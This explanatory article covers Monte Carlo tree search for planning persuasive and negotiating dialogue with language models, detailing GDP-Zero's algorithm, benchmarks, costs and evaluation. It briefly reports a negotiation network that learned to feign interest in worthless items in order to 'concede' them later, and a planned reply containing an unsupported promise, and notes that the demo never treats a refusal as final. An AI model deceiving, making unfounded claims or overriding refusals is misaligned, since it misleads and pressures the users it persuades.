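# Monte Carlo tree search for dialogue planning with language models as simulated users

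## What does it mean to plan a conversation by search?

A goal-oriented dialogue is a conversation in which a computer system tries to bring about a set outcome, such as a donation to charity, a good price or a calmer user. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, write fluent replies, but on their own they mostly respond to the last message rather than steer the conversation. One remedy, called lookahead, is to simulate several ways the conversation might go before each reply, with a language model writing both sides. The system then makes the move whose simulated outcomes look best. These simulations are usually organised with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that became well known through programs that play the board game Go.

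*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) includes a conversation that shows why lookahead might help. A chatbot without lookahead was raising money for Save the Children, an international charity. It greeted the user, asked whether they knew the charity, and described its work. The user said they would rather give to charities working in the United States. The chatbot then asked for a small donation. A request has an obvious appeal because no other move can get an immediate yes. The user declined, repeated that local causes came first, and never changed their mind.

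*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) records a conversation between two people in which the persuader took longer to ask for a donation to the same charity. The persuader asked about children's rights, linked to the charity's website, described children living through the war in Syria and mentioned an intention to donate, before asking for money in the seventh turn. The other person offered to match the donation, and they settled on 30 cents each.

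Two conversations with different people prove little. The second person ran a small charity in the Philippines and may have needed no persuading. Ideally, a system would compare how the same person, at the same moment, responds to the quick request and to the slower approach. That is impossible with real people, but simulation offers a rough substitute.

### A conversation as a decision process

To let a computer calculate the comparison, researchers model the conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when the results depend partly on chance. The state $s$ is the whole conversation so far. The action $a$ is a dialogue act, a named type of move such as "logical appeal" or "propose a donation". The planner picks the act, and a language model then puts it into words. Adding this message and the user's reply to the history gives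 a new state $s'$. Because the same person might reply in many ways, $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R$ measures how much a step achieved.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, gave the practical reason for planning over acts rather than sentences. When earlier researchers trained negotiating systems to maximise a reward word by word, the systems often drifted into ungrammatical or repetitive text. He, Chen and colleagues therefore let the planner choose only a coarse move, such as proposing 150 dollars, and left the wording to a separate component. Planning over acts also narrows the choice to perhaps ten options per turn, whereas the number of possible sentences is endless.

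The best action is the one with the highest expected reward over the rest of the conversation. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, write this as

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

where $V(s')$ is the most that the system can expect to collect from the new state onwards, and $\gamma$, a discount between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count a little less. (Their actions are complete replies, but the rule is the same for dialogue acts.)

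An example with invented numbers shows what the $V$ term does. Suppose a donation is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and ends the conversation, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Asking now has a 30% chance of success, so it is worth 0.3. Answering the user's objection first earns nothing this turn but raises the chance of a yes next turn to 50%, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A system that considers only the immediate reward would compare 0.3 with 0 and ask now. The $V$ term adds the expected reward from the next turn, so the system compares 0.3 with 0.45 and answers the objection first.

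Waiting is not a good policy in general. Yu and colleagues print another conversation, in which the planner did search and the chatbot made the same four moves in the same order as in the failed one: greeting, question, logical appeal, request. That user had just called the charity's record impressive, and said yes. The value of an act depends on the state of the conversation, so no fixed script works in every case.

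### The four steps of the search

Nobody can compute the formula exactly because there are far too many possible conversations, so MCTS estimates the answer by sampling. It grows a tree whose root is the current state of the conversation and whose branches are dialogue acts, repeating four steps for as many rounds as time allows.

In selection, the search walks down the tree from the root, choosing one act at each level. It prefers acts that have done well so far, but it also gives a bonus to acts that it has rarely tried. In the common version that Chen and colleagues describe, it takes the act with the highest

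$$Q(s,a) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the act so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to that point in the conversation, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favors less-tried acts. Suppose that after ten rounds "logical appeal" has an average of 0.4 from six tries, "propose a donation" 0.3 from three, and "emotion appeal" 0.2 from one. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 1.02, 1.18 and 1.72. The search tries the emotion appeal next, although its average is the lowest, because an average from one try is unreliable.

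When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, expansion adds the acts available there as new branches. Evaluation then estimates how promising the simulated conversation is at that point. Some versions simulate several more turns and add up the rewards, while others score the conversation directly. Backpropagation uses the result to update the visit count and average score of every act along the path. If the emotion appeal now scores −0.2, its average falls from 0.2 to 0, and the next round explores "propose a donation" instead. After the last round, the planner usually chooses the act that the search visited most often.

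A dialogue planner must predict how the person will reply to each act it considers, whereas a Go program can compute the next position from the rules. A language model can fill four roles in this search. As the system, it writes an utterance that carries out the chosen dialogue act. As the simulated user, it replies as the human partner would. As the evaluator, it estimates how close the conversation is to its goal, and the search uses this estimate as the value. It can also provide the prior, a probability for each act before any simulation, so that the search tries plausible acts first. GDP-Zero, a planner by Yu and colleagues, uses one model for all four roles.

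### Four test tasks

Researchers test these planners mostly on four collections of conversations between crowdworkers, people whom the researchers paid online for short tasks.

| Collection | What the system tries to achieve | Size | Acts the planner chooses among | Do the partners' goals conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | A donation to Save the Children | 1,017 conversations, 300 of them annotated | 7 in GDP-Zero | Often |
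| CraigslistBargain | A low price for the buyer | 6,682 conversations | 11 | Yes |
| ESConv | Less distress for the user | 1,300 conversations | 8 | No |
| CIMA | A correct translation into Italian | 1,135 exercises | 5 | No |

In PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues told one participant to persuade another to donate part of their actual pay for the task to a charity. The other participant knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Each then privately entered a donation, and 54% of those being persuaded gave something. Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations using ten strategies, including logical, emotional and credibility appeals, personal stories, and "foot-in-the-door" (starting with a small request). Yu and colleagues kept four of the ten and added a greeting, a request for a donation and "other". They dropped strategies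 such as the personal story, which suit a human persuader but not a chatbot.

To build CraigslistBargain, He and colleagues had pairs of workers haggle over 1,402 real advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist. Both sides saw the listed price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. Other researchers later added the eleven acts, which are mostly about prices and information, such as asking a question, proposing a counter-price, agreeing or disagreeing.

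Liu, Zheng and colleagues introduced ESConv, a collection of emotional-support conversations, in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021). In each conversation, one worker described a personal problem and another tried to help, after a training course that only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The eight support strategies, such as questions, reflection of feelings and suggestions, belong to three stages: exploring the problem, comforting, and moving to action. The task suits a planner because the order matters. Liu and colleagues warn that advice can offend or even harm if it comes before the supporter understands the problem. Comfort without any push towards action may leave the person no closer to solving it. ESConv has become a standard collection, and *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, found 330 citations of it by June 2025.

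CIMA is the simplest of the four. A teacher helps a student translate an English phrase into Italian, using five kinds of act: hints, questions, corrections, confirmations and anything else.

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao et al., 2024) classes ESConv and CIMA as collaborative, since both partners want the same thing, and CraigslistBargain as non-collaborative, since every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either class, because some users are glad to donate their money and others are not, but the system pursues the donation either way.

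### How planners are scored

The most influential test protocol comes from *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its planner, PPDPP, is a small language model that selects the next dialogue act from the conversation so far in a single step, without search. Deng and colleagues trained it first on annotated human conversations and then by trial and error in 1,000 simulated ones.

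In the self-play test, one copy of ChatGPT plays the system and receives the planner's act as an instruction. A second copy plays the user and is given only its role and the conversation so far. The prompt for the simulated student has to say that the student does not know the Italian translation, because the underlying model can produce it. After each turn, a third copy judges whether the system has reached its goal. The conversation ends when the judgment is positive, or after eight turns.

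The judge answers a multiple-choice question. In emotional support, for example, the choices are that the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or that the problem is solved (1). Deng and colleagues draw ten answers and average them. They define success in one place as an average of at least 0.5 and in another as an average above 0.5. The difference matters because ten answers of "feels better" average exactly 0.5. The rule for bargaining is stricter, since all ten answers must be that there is a deal.

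From these conversations come the figures that nearly every paper in the field reports. The success rate (SR) is the share of test conversations in which the system reaches its goal within the turn limit. The average turns (AT) is the mean number of turns that a conversation takes, and lower is better. Bargaining needs a further measure, because a buyer can always get a deal by paying the full price. The sale-to-list ratio (SL) locates the agreed price between the two targets:

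$$\text{SL} = \frac{\text{deal price} - \text{seller's target}}{\text{buyer's target} - \text{seller's target}}$$

In one CraigslistBargain dialogue, two workers negotiated over a television listed at $275. The buyer's target was $192, and they agreed on $225. The ratio is (225 − 275) / (192 − 275) = −50 / −83, or about 0.60, which means the price moved about three fifths of the way from the listed price to the buyer's target. The buyer also got free delivery, which the ratio doesn't include. A failed negotiation scores 0, the same as buying at the listed price.

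A buyer who pushes harder gets better prices but more refusals, so the sale-to-list ratio (SL) can rise while the success rate (SR) falls. After training on human conversations alone, PPDPP closed a deal in 66% of the bargaining tests, with an average SL of 0.23. Practice against the simulated seller raised the average SL to 0.34 but lowered SR to 61%.

The test sets are small, so a gain of a few percentage points represents only a few more successes. On ESConv, PPDPP raised the success rate from 76.9% for plain ChatGPT to 84.6%, or from 100 to 110 successes in 130 test cases. The conversations are also short, with eight turns of one message from each side, or sixteen messages in total. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports a mean of 29.5 messages for the human conversations in ESConv, the shortest of which has sixteen.

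Deng and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts as judge with human labels on 50 simulated conversations per task, and its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) were above 93. Annotators also compared the simulated user's messages with those of real participants, and more often preferred the simulated ones for naturalness and fit with the role. However, a natural-sounding message is not necessarily what a real person would have said.

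### Planning before language-model simulators

Simulating a conversation before speaking is an older idea than ChatGPT. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied a game in which two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of what the items are worth. They trained a neural network on 5,808 human negotiations to imitate both sides. In what they called dialogue rollouts, the network generated ten candidate messages at each turn, simulated the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average score.

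Against a copy of the imitating network, rollouts raised the average score from 5.4 to 7.3 out of 10. Against people, the gain was much smaller, from 4.7 to 5.2. The strongest version, which combined rollouts with practice against the network, scored 8.3 in simulation but 4.6 with people, no better than plain imitation. It reached agreement in 94% of its negotiations with the network but only 57% of those with humans. Lewis and colleagues explain that people often chose to get nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partner did not capture this. The network also learned, without being programmed to deceive, to feign interest in worthless items so that it could "concede" them later, because this raised its score.

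Rollouts put the same effort into every candidate. Lewis and colleagues suggested moving to MCTS, which shifts effort towards the promising ones, and Yu and colleagues trace how others did so. In 2020 Youngsoo Jang, Jongmin Lee and Kee-Eung Kim used MCTS to train a neural network that chooses the system's moves, and Sihan Wang and colleagues combined MCTS with separate networks to simulate the user and estimate values.

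The main limit was that every such network had to learn from examples. Training a simulated user requires recorded conversations of the right kind, and for a planner that works with dialogue acts, someone also has to label each message. Even good labels are of limited help in persuasion, since two skilled persuaders may do different things at the same point. When Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on PersuasionForGood to predict the persuader's next act, the best were right only 18% to 25% of the time. One odd reply from a poorly trained simulator also distorts the rest of the simulated conversation.

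Large language models removed most of the work of building a simulated user, because they can play a role from a written description. The prompt for the simulated user in GDP-Zero contains a few lines about its situation, one example conversation, and a list of five reactions ranging from refusing to donating. There is no training step, so moving to another task means rewriting the prompt rather than collecting and labelling a new set of conversations, as was needed before.

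## How does the search choose the next thing to say?

GDP-Zero, the planner in which one language model fills all four roles, gets its numbers by counting and averaging what the model writes. Many later planners start from this design, so its details matter beyond its own task of raising money for one charity. Yu and colleagues describe the algorithm in a paper and also released the program, which differs from the paper in one important formula and fills in steps that the paper leaves out.

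Each time the user sends a message, the planner builds a new tree and runs a fixed number of rounds, $n$. A typical round simulates one more exchange (a message from the system and a reply from the user) and scores the result. After the last round, the planner returns a dialogue act and a message that carries it out. Yu and colleagues set $n$ to 10 when their system talked to people.

### Seven acts and a first guess

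The planner chooses among seven acts, and each comes with a one-sentence instruction for the model that writes the message.

| Dialogue act | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Reasoning and evidence |
| Emotion appeal | An appeal to the user's emotions |
| Credibility appeal | The charity's impact, as a sign that it is trustworthy |
| Task-related inquiry | A question about what the user knows or thinks of the charity |
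| Propose a donation | A request for a small donation |
| Greeting | A greeting |
| Other | A reply without any persuasive strategy |

To write a message, the model receives a short description of the charity, an example conversation, the current conversation and the instruction for the chosen act. The same model then plays the user. It first writes one of five labels (no donation, negative reaction, neutral, positive reaction, donate) and then the reply itself. The code sets the temperature, which controls how varied the model's output is, higher for the user (1.1) than for the system (0.7).

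Before trying any act, the planner asks the model which act should come next. It samples fifteen answers and turns the counts into the prior:

$$P(a) = \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{15 + 7}$$

Suppose the model names the logical appeal eight times, the emotion appeal four times, "propose a donation" twice and the credibility appeal once. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to each act's count, so the priors for these four acts are 9/22, 5/22, 3/22 and 2/22, and each of the three acts the model never named gets 1/22. Without smoothing, an unnamed act would have a prior of zero, and the search would hardly ever try it because the selection formula multiplies by the prior.

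The prior can choose the next dialogue act without any search. When Yu and colleagues compared GDP-Zero with plain ChatGPT, the plain version used the act with the highest prior probability. Search can improve on this only by choosing a different act or by finding a better wording for the same one.

### How the evaluator scores a conversation

Suppose a round has just simulated a logical appeal and the user's reply. To check whether the conversation is now closer to a donation, the planner adds a test question from the persuader: "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?" The model, playing the user, answers it ten times. The planner uses only the labels of these answers and keeps neither the question nor the answers in the simulated conversation.

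Each label has a score. "No donation" counts as −1, a negative reaction as −0.5, a neutral one as 0, a positive one as 0.5, and a donation as 1. The value estimate is the mean of the ten. With two donations, five positive reactions, two neutral ones and one negative one, it is

$$\frac{2(1) + 5(0.5) + 2(0) + 1(-0.5)}{10} = 0.4$$

This number can be negative, and a higher value doesn't always mean that success is more likely, although Yu and colleagues present it as a model of the probability that the conversation leads to success. Ten positive reactions without a donation average 0.5, while seven donations and three refusals average 0.4, so the search would favor the first conversation even though it produced no donations.

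The estimate is also noisy. If the model's true probabilities matched the proportions in the example, another ten answers would typically give an estimate about 0.14 higher or lower. A difference of 0.1 between two acts therefore means little until the search has tried both several times.

The evaluator is also not independent of the simulated user. The same model plays both roles, with almost the same prompt, so the evaluator's scores are in effect early predictions of the simulated user's decision. If the model simulates a user who is too generous, the replies and the scores will both be too generous, and nothing inside the search can correct this.

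The code skips the evaluator in one case. When a simulated reply already carries the label "donate", the branch ends there with a value of 1. One simulated yes is thus worth as much as ten donations out of ten from the evaluator. (This helps "propose a donation" in particular, since a user rarely donates before anyone asks.)

When the simulated user refuses, the search continues planning from that point in the branch. The demonstration program in *GDP-Zero* treats real users similarly. If it classifies a user's message as "no donation", it changes the label to "negative reaction", and it changes "donate" to "positive reaction". The conversation continues until the user quits. This may be sensible for a demonstration, but it means that the planner never treats a refusal as final.

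### Which act to try next

Once a round has its value estimate $v$, backpropagation updates the running averages:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{v - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s,a)$ already includes the new try. The first result replaces whatever number the act started with, and each later result moves the average by less. Although the paper's formal definition of the problem includes the discount $\gamma$, the updates never use it. A donation three turns from now counts as much as one in the next turn, so the planner has no direct reason to be quick.

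The selection formula comes from Go programs and has the name PUCT, for "predictor upper confidence tree bound". Like the more common formula, it adds a bonus for acts that the search has rarely tried, but the bonus is larger for acts with a high prior. In the released code, the search picks the act with the highest

$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

As before, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried this act at this point, and $N(s)$ is the total for all acts at this point. The constant $c$ replaces $\lambda$ as the weight of the bonus, and Yu and colleagues set it to 1.

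The formula that Yu and colleagues print omits the prior, $P(s,a)$, almost certainly by mistake. Their algorithm includes a step that calculates the prior from fifteen samples at every new node, and the printed formula would leave the result unused. The code does multiply by the prior, so anyone who rebuilt the planner from the paper alone would get a different search.

The difference is large when there are few rounds. The printed formula gives all untried acts the same score, which is usually higher than the score of an act the search has already tried, so the search would spend most of its first seven tries going through the list, including the greeting. The more common formula in the previous section has the same effect because its bonus is infinite for an untried act. With the prior, the search can ignore an act altogether.

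How easily the search tries a new act depends on $Q_0$, the starting value used in place of an untried act's average. An act that the model never named, with a prior of 1/22, has a bonus of only √8/22, or about 0.13, even before the last of ten rounds. If $Q_0$ is 0 and some other act's score stays above 0.13 throughout, the search never tries the unnamed act. Raising $Q_0$ to 0.25 lifts the unnamed act's score to 0.38 and gives it a better chance of being tried. Yu and colleagues used 0.25 in the conversations with people.

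### One search by hand

This example, with three acts and invented results, shows how the parts work together. The priors are 0.5 for the logical appeal, 0.3 for the emotion appeal and 0.2 for "propose a donation". The constant $c$ is 1 and the starting value is 0. The first round only calculates the priors at the root, so the tries begin in the second. Each row gives the scores $U$ just before a try, the act with the highest score, and the value the try returned.

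| Try | Logical appeal | Emotion appeal | Propose a donation | Act tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Logical appeal | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Logical appeal | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.28 | Emotion appeal | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.35 | Emotion appeal | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Emotion appeal | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.45 | Emotion appeal | 0.30 |
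| 7 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.49 | Propose a donation | – |

Before the first try, $N(s)$ is 0, so every bonus is 0 and the acts tie. The code breaks the tie by replacing $N(s)$ with a tiny positive number, which gives the act with the highest prior the highest score. That act is the logical appeal, so the search tries it first and gets 0.1.

For the second try, the logical appeal scores 0.1 + 0.5 × √1 / 2 = 0.35. The emotion appeal has no results yet, so it scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. The search chooses the logical appeal again, but this time it returns −0.1. Its average falls to 0, and its bonus shrinks because the search now divides by 3. The emotion appeal now has the higher score, so the search chooses it for the third try, and it returns 0.4.

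From then on, the emotion appeal's results keep its score the highest, even though its bonus gets smaller with each try. Its average after four tries is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.3) / 4, or about 0.34. If the search stops after six tries, the logical appeal has two visits, the emotion appeal has four and "propose a donation" has none. The planner chooses the most visited act, so it makes an emotion appeal, whereas ChatGPT without search would have made a logical one.

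A seventh try would go to "propose a donation", which scores 0.490 against 0.484 for the next-best act. The proposal had the lowest prior and has not been tried yet, but its bonus grew each time the search tried another act, from 0.2 before the second try to 0.49 before the seventh. With the formula as printed in the paper, the search would have tried all three acts within the first three tries.

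Suppose the proposal then returned 0.6. It would have the highest average of the three, but if the search ended there, the planner would still make an emotion appeal, which would have four visits to the proposal's one. Choosing by visits protects the planner from a single lucky result. If the search went on, the proposal would score far above the others at the eighth try and could soon catch up in visits. In a short search it may not have time to catch up, and an act with a low prior often gets its first try late. When $n$ is small, the planner's choice therefore depends more on the model's first guess.

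The four results for the emotion appeal in the table do not all measure the same thing. On the first try, the search simulates an emotion appeal and a reply, reaches a new node, and scores the conversation there. On the second try, this node already exists, so the search chooses a further act below it, simulates that as well, and scores the longer conversation. Every return to an act therefore simulates at least one exchange beyond it. The average mixes the user's willingness after the act alone with their willingness after the act and a good follow-up, and the scores that include a follow-up count for more as the visits increase. The lookahead comes from these repeat visits, and in a search of ten rounds it rarely goes deeper than a few exchanges.

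### Why the tree stores acts and not words

Go programs use closed-loop search, in which every node is one exact position. If a dialogue planner does the same, each node is the full text of the conversation so far. The first simulated reply to an act therefore becomes a permanent part of the tree, and every later visit to that branch continues from that reply.

Suppose most simulated users respond well to an emotion appeal, with results around 0.4, but one in ten says something odd. One might say they lost their job that morning, after which results drop to around −0.6. If this reply comes first, a closed-loop tree places everything else below it. Each later message may make sense for someone who has just lost their job, but the real user probably hasn't, so the branch concerns the wrong situation. More rounds don't help, because they all start from the same reply. The average stays near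 −0.6, and the search soon stops choosing an act that would have worked.

GDP-Zero uses open-loop search instead. A node stores only a sequence of acts, such as "emotion appeal, then propose a donation", and the search can write new messages and replies on each visit. Researchers had earlier used this design for video games with random events. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) defines each node below the root as representing all the game states that one sequence of actions can lead to. In dialogue, a node represents all the conversations that could result from the same sequence of acts.

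Generating new text on every visit would be slow, so each node caches up to $k$ simulated exchanges. Each visit adds a new exchange until the cache is full, and after that the search draws a stored one at random. Yu and colleagues mostly used $k = 3$. Storing several exchanges also reduces the effect of the system's errors, since the model sometimes writes a message that doesn't carry out the intended act.

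With three exchanges, the chance that every reply is odd falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. However, the chance of at least one odd reply is 27%, and a single one would lower the average from 0.4 to about 0.07 if all three counted equally. The cache therefore reduces the effect of a bad simulation but does not eliminate it. The search also calculates a node's prior only once, from the first conversation that reaches it, so an odd first reply continues to influence which acts the search tries next.

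Open-loop search can't plan different replies to different user reactions. Suppose an emotion appeal leaves half of the simulated users eager and the other half irritated. Proposing a donation next would score 1 with the eager users and −1 with the irritated ones, for an average of 0. Asking a question would score 0.2 with both. The open-loop tree has a single node for "after the emotion appeal", so it must choose one follow-up for both groups. The question is the better choice, which gives the emotion appeal a value of about 0.2. A real persuader would see how the person reacted, then propose a donation to the eager users and ask the irritated ones a question, for an average of (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. If a logical appeal reliably leads to 0.4, open-loop search picks it over the emotion appeal, even though the emotion appeal is the better option for a persuader who can react.

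Planning researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms, extended version* (2018) acknowledges that a fixed sequence of actions is usually worse than a plan that depends on the state, but argues that a system can still do well, with fewer samples, if it carries out only the first action and then searches again. GDP-Zero does this by building a new tree after each real reply, so it never has to ask an irritated user for money just to follow an earlier plan. Searching again does not correct the first choice, though, because the search has already undervalued the emotion appeal by then.

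Phan, Chan and Koenig, in *Counterfactual Online Learning for Open-Loop Monte-Carlo Planning*, are more critical. They write that open-loop methods save memory by ignoring observations, which in a conversation are the user's replies, but generally perform worse than closed-loop ones. Against this, the usual closed-loop methods build enormous trees, with a branch for each possible observation. A planner with ten rounds and an unlimited number of possible replies can't do so. The realistic alternative for GDP-Zero is a closed-loop tree with one frozen reply per act, and this is what Yu and colleagues tested. (If the replies weren't frozen, almost every visit would create a new node, and the tree would never grow past its first level.)

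Open-loop search did better than closed-loop search in that test, but only slightly when neither version could choose between wordings. ChatGPT judged whether each planned message was more persuasive than what a human persuader had written at the same point. When ChatGPT also ran the search, the open-loop version won 91% of these comparisons and the closed-loop version won 88%. With Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing code, they won 45% and 39%. But the closed-loop version had only one wording per act, so it also lacked the step that picks the best wording. When Yu and colleagues removed this step from the open-loop version too, its win rate with Codex fell to 41%, and the remaining lead of under two points is smaller than the variation between runs. With ChatGPT, the lead stayed at about three points.

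### Choosing the wording

After the last round, GDP-Zero sends a cached message instead of writing a new one. The cache holds up to $k$ messages that carry out the chosen act, each with a running average, and GDP-Zero picks the one with the highest average. Yu and colleagues call this step response selection.

In the search above, with $k = 3$, the first three tries of the emotion appeal would each have produced a different message, and the fourth would have reused one of them. The results were 0.4, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.3. If the fourth try reused the second or third message, the first message has the highest average, 0.4. If it reused the first, that message's average falls to 0.35 and ties with the third. The first message leads by at most 0.075, and its 0.4 comes from only one set of ten sampled answers, so chance could easily have produced the lead.

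Another problem in the code makes response selection less precise than the paper's description implies. When the search returns to an act, it writes a new exchange or draws one from the cache, then draws again from the whole cache to decide which conversation to continue. The final score goes to the message it wrote or drew first, even if the simulated conversation continued from a different one. With three messages in the cache, this happens in about two thirds of return visits, so a message's average partly measures how well the other messages did. This doesn't harm the choice of act, because all the messages in the cache belong to the same act. But it may be one reason why response selection made almost no difference when ChatGPT ran the search (91.1% with it and 91.0% without).

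### What one reply costs

The cost of a search depends mainly on how much text the model has to generate. A completion is one piece of generated text, whether a full message or a single label. When a round simulates one exchange and reaches a new node, it needs

- 1 completion for the system's message,
- 1 for the simulated user's reply,
- 15 for the prior, and
- 10 for the value estimate,

which makes 27. The opening round simulates nothing and needs only the 25 for the prior and the value estimate. Some rounds need more than 27, because a return visit to a node whose cache isn't full adds another exchange on the way down. If $m$ is the total number of exchanges that the search simulates, the whole search needs

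$$25n + 2m$$

completions, where $m$ lies between $n - 1$ and $k(n-1)$. (Rounds that end in a simulated donation are cheaper, since they skip the 25.) The table sets these totals beside the running times that Yu and colleagues measured for a single reply.

| Rounds ($n$) | Cache size ($k$) | Completions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 133–149 | 18 s |
| 10 | 1 | 268 | 16 s |
| 10 | 2 | 268–286 | 29 s |
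| 10 | 3 | 268–304 | 36 s |
| 20 | 3 | 538–614 | 75 s |
| 50 | 3 | 1,348–1,544 | 740 s |

Up to 20 rounds, the time grows roughly in proportion to $n$. A 50-round search uses two and a half times as many completions as a 20-round search but takes ten times as long. The likely cause is OpenAI's limit on how fast a customer may send requests, which Yu and colleagues mention as a constraint. Their program waits and tries again whenever a request fails.

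Raising $k$ from one cached exchange to three adds at most 13% to the number of completions but more than doubles the time, because some completions take longer than others. The program asks for all fifteen prior samples in one request and all ten of the evaluator's answers in another, and each is only a label of a few words. An exchange needs two requests, one after the other, because the simulated user can't reply until the message has been written. The message and reply can also be much longer than the labels. A ten-round search needs 38 requests with $k = 1$ and up to 74 with $k = 3$, an increase much closer to the measured difference in time.

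The planner repeats this search at every turn, because it discards the tree once the real user has replied. Planning ten messages would take around 2,700 to 3,000 completions and, at the settings Yu and colleagues used with people, about six minutes of waiting. They suggested running parts of the search in parallel or keeping the still-relevant part of the old tree. Other researchers have since found ways to avoid most of the search.

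## Are people more persuaded when the system plans ahead?

The six minutes of searching for a ten-message conversation are only worthwhile if they change how people respond. In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero first by having ChatGPT judge single replies, then by having paid crowdworkers hold whole conversations with the system. Both tests used the April 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Today's models are far stronger, and search may add less to a model that already makes good moves without it.

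### ChatGPT as the judge

For the first test, Yu and colleagues took 20 conversations from PersuasionForGood, which gave them 154 points where the persuader was about to speak. At each point they generated one reply with search and one without. They then gave ChatGPT the conversation so far and had it choose the reply that would better help the persuader get a donation, with "can't tell" as a third option. They repeated this five times for each pair and took the majority answer.

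With five rounds of search, the planned reply won 50.65% of the comparisons, barely better than chance. With 50 rounds it won 59.32%, but each reply took 740 seconds. The table also shows how often each version beat the human persuader's reply. All the searches cached up to three exchanges per node.

| Rounds ($n$) | Starting value ($Q_0$) | Wins against plain ChatGPT | Wins against the human's reply |
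|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | – | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 50.9% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 0 | 53.2% | 88.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 59.3% | 89.8% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 0.5 | 53.0% | – |

Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically differed by one to three percentage points. But every run used the same 154 turns, and another set of turns would have given different results. For a single run, this adds a standard error of about 4 points, and more if turns from the same conversation tend to give similar results. The results for 5, 10 and 20 rounds with $Q_0 = 0$ are therefore compatible with no benefit. The result for 50 rounds probably reflects a real but modest preference.

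Raising the starting value to 0.25, which makes the search more likely to try new acts, improved the results almost as much as raising the number of rounds to 50, and it took no extra time. Part of this gain may be due to chance, since a starting value of 0.5 led to a much smaller improvement.

Search made no clear difference in comparisons with human persuaders. ChatGPT preferred the system's reply to the human's about nine times in ten, whether or not the system had planned it.

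An example from Yu and colleagues suggests what search can add. The user asked what the charity does for children and mentioned not being a fan of donating just for promotion. Plain ChatGPT listed the charity's services. GDP-Zero listed them too, then promised that the donation would go to these programs rather than to promotion. The promise answers the objection, but nothing in the background information given to the model supports it. Neither the search nor the judge checks whether a claim is true.

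Yu and colleagues suspected that planning helps most with reluctant users. In the version with ten rounds and a starting value of 0.25, the planned reply won 70.59% of the time after a negative message from the user and 59.26% after a positive one. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because even if each of the 154 turns fell into one of these two groups, the 11-point gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error.

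Yu and colleagues also found that the judge, ChatGPT, was biased towards option A. When the two replies were identical, it still chose A in 95.45% of cases instead of answering that it couldn't tell. They therefore randomized the order of the replies, which keeps the bias from favoring either system. But the judge may still pick A whenever it detects little difference between the replies. The results of those comparisons would then be random, which would pull the win rate towards 50% and may hide part of the benefit of search.

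Length could bias the result the other way, since ChatGPT tended to choose the longer reply. The correlation was weak, though, at 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in its choices, and a longer reply may contain a better argument.

A more basic problem is that gpt-3.5-turbo filled every role. The search picks messages that get a good response from it as the simulated user, and it then judges how persuasive those messages are, so a win partly reflects consistency between the model's responses and its judgments.

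### Removing parts of the search

The previous section's comparison of open-loop and closed-loop search comes from ablations, in which Yu and colleagues removed one part of the 20-round search at a time. They measured each version's win rate against the human-written replies. Comparing these win rates with the results without search shows how much of the benefit each part accounts for.

| Version | Wins with ChatGPT | Wins with Codex |
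|---|---|---|
| No search | 87.2% | 38.1% |
| Full search | 91.1% | 45.5% |
| Closed-loop search | 88.1% | 39.2% |
| No response selection | 91.0% | 40.8% |

With either model, closed-loop search was only about one point better than no search. Taken at face value, this means nearly all the benefit comes from storing acts instead of fixed wording and, with Codex, also from choosing among several wordings.

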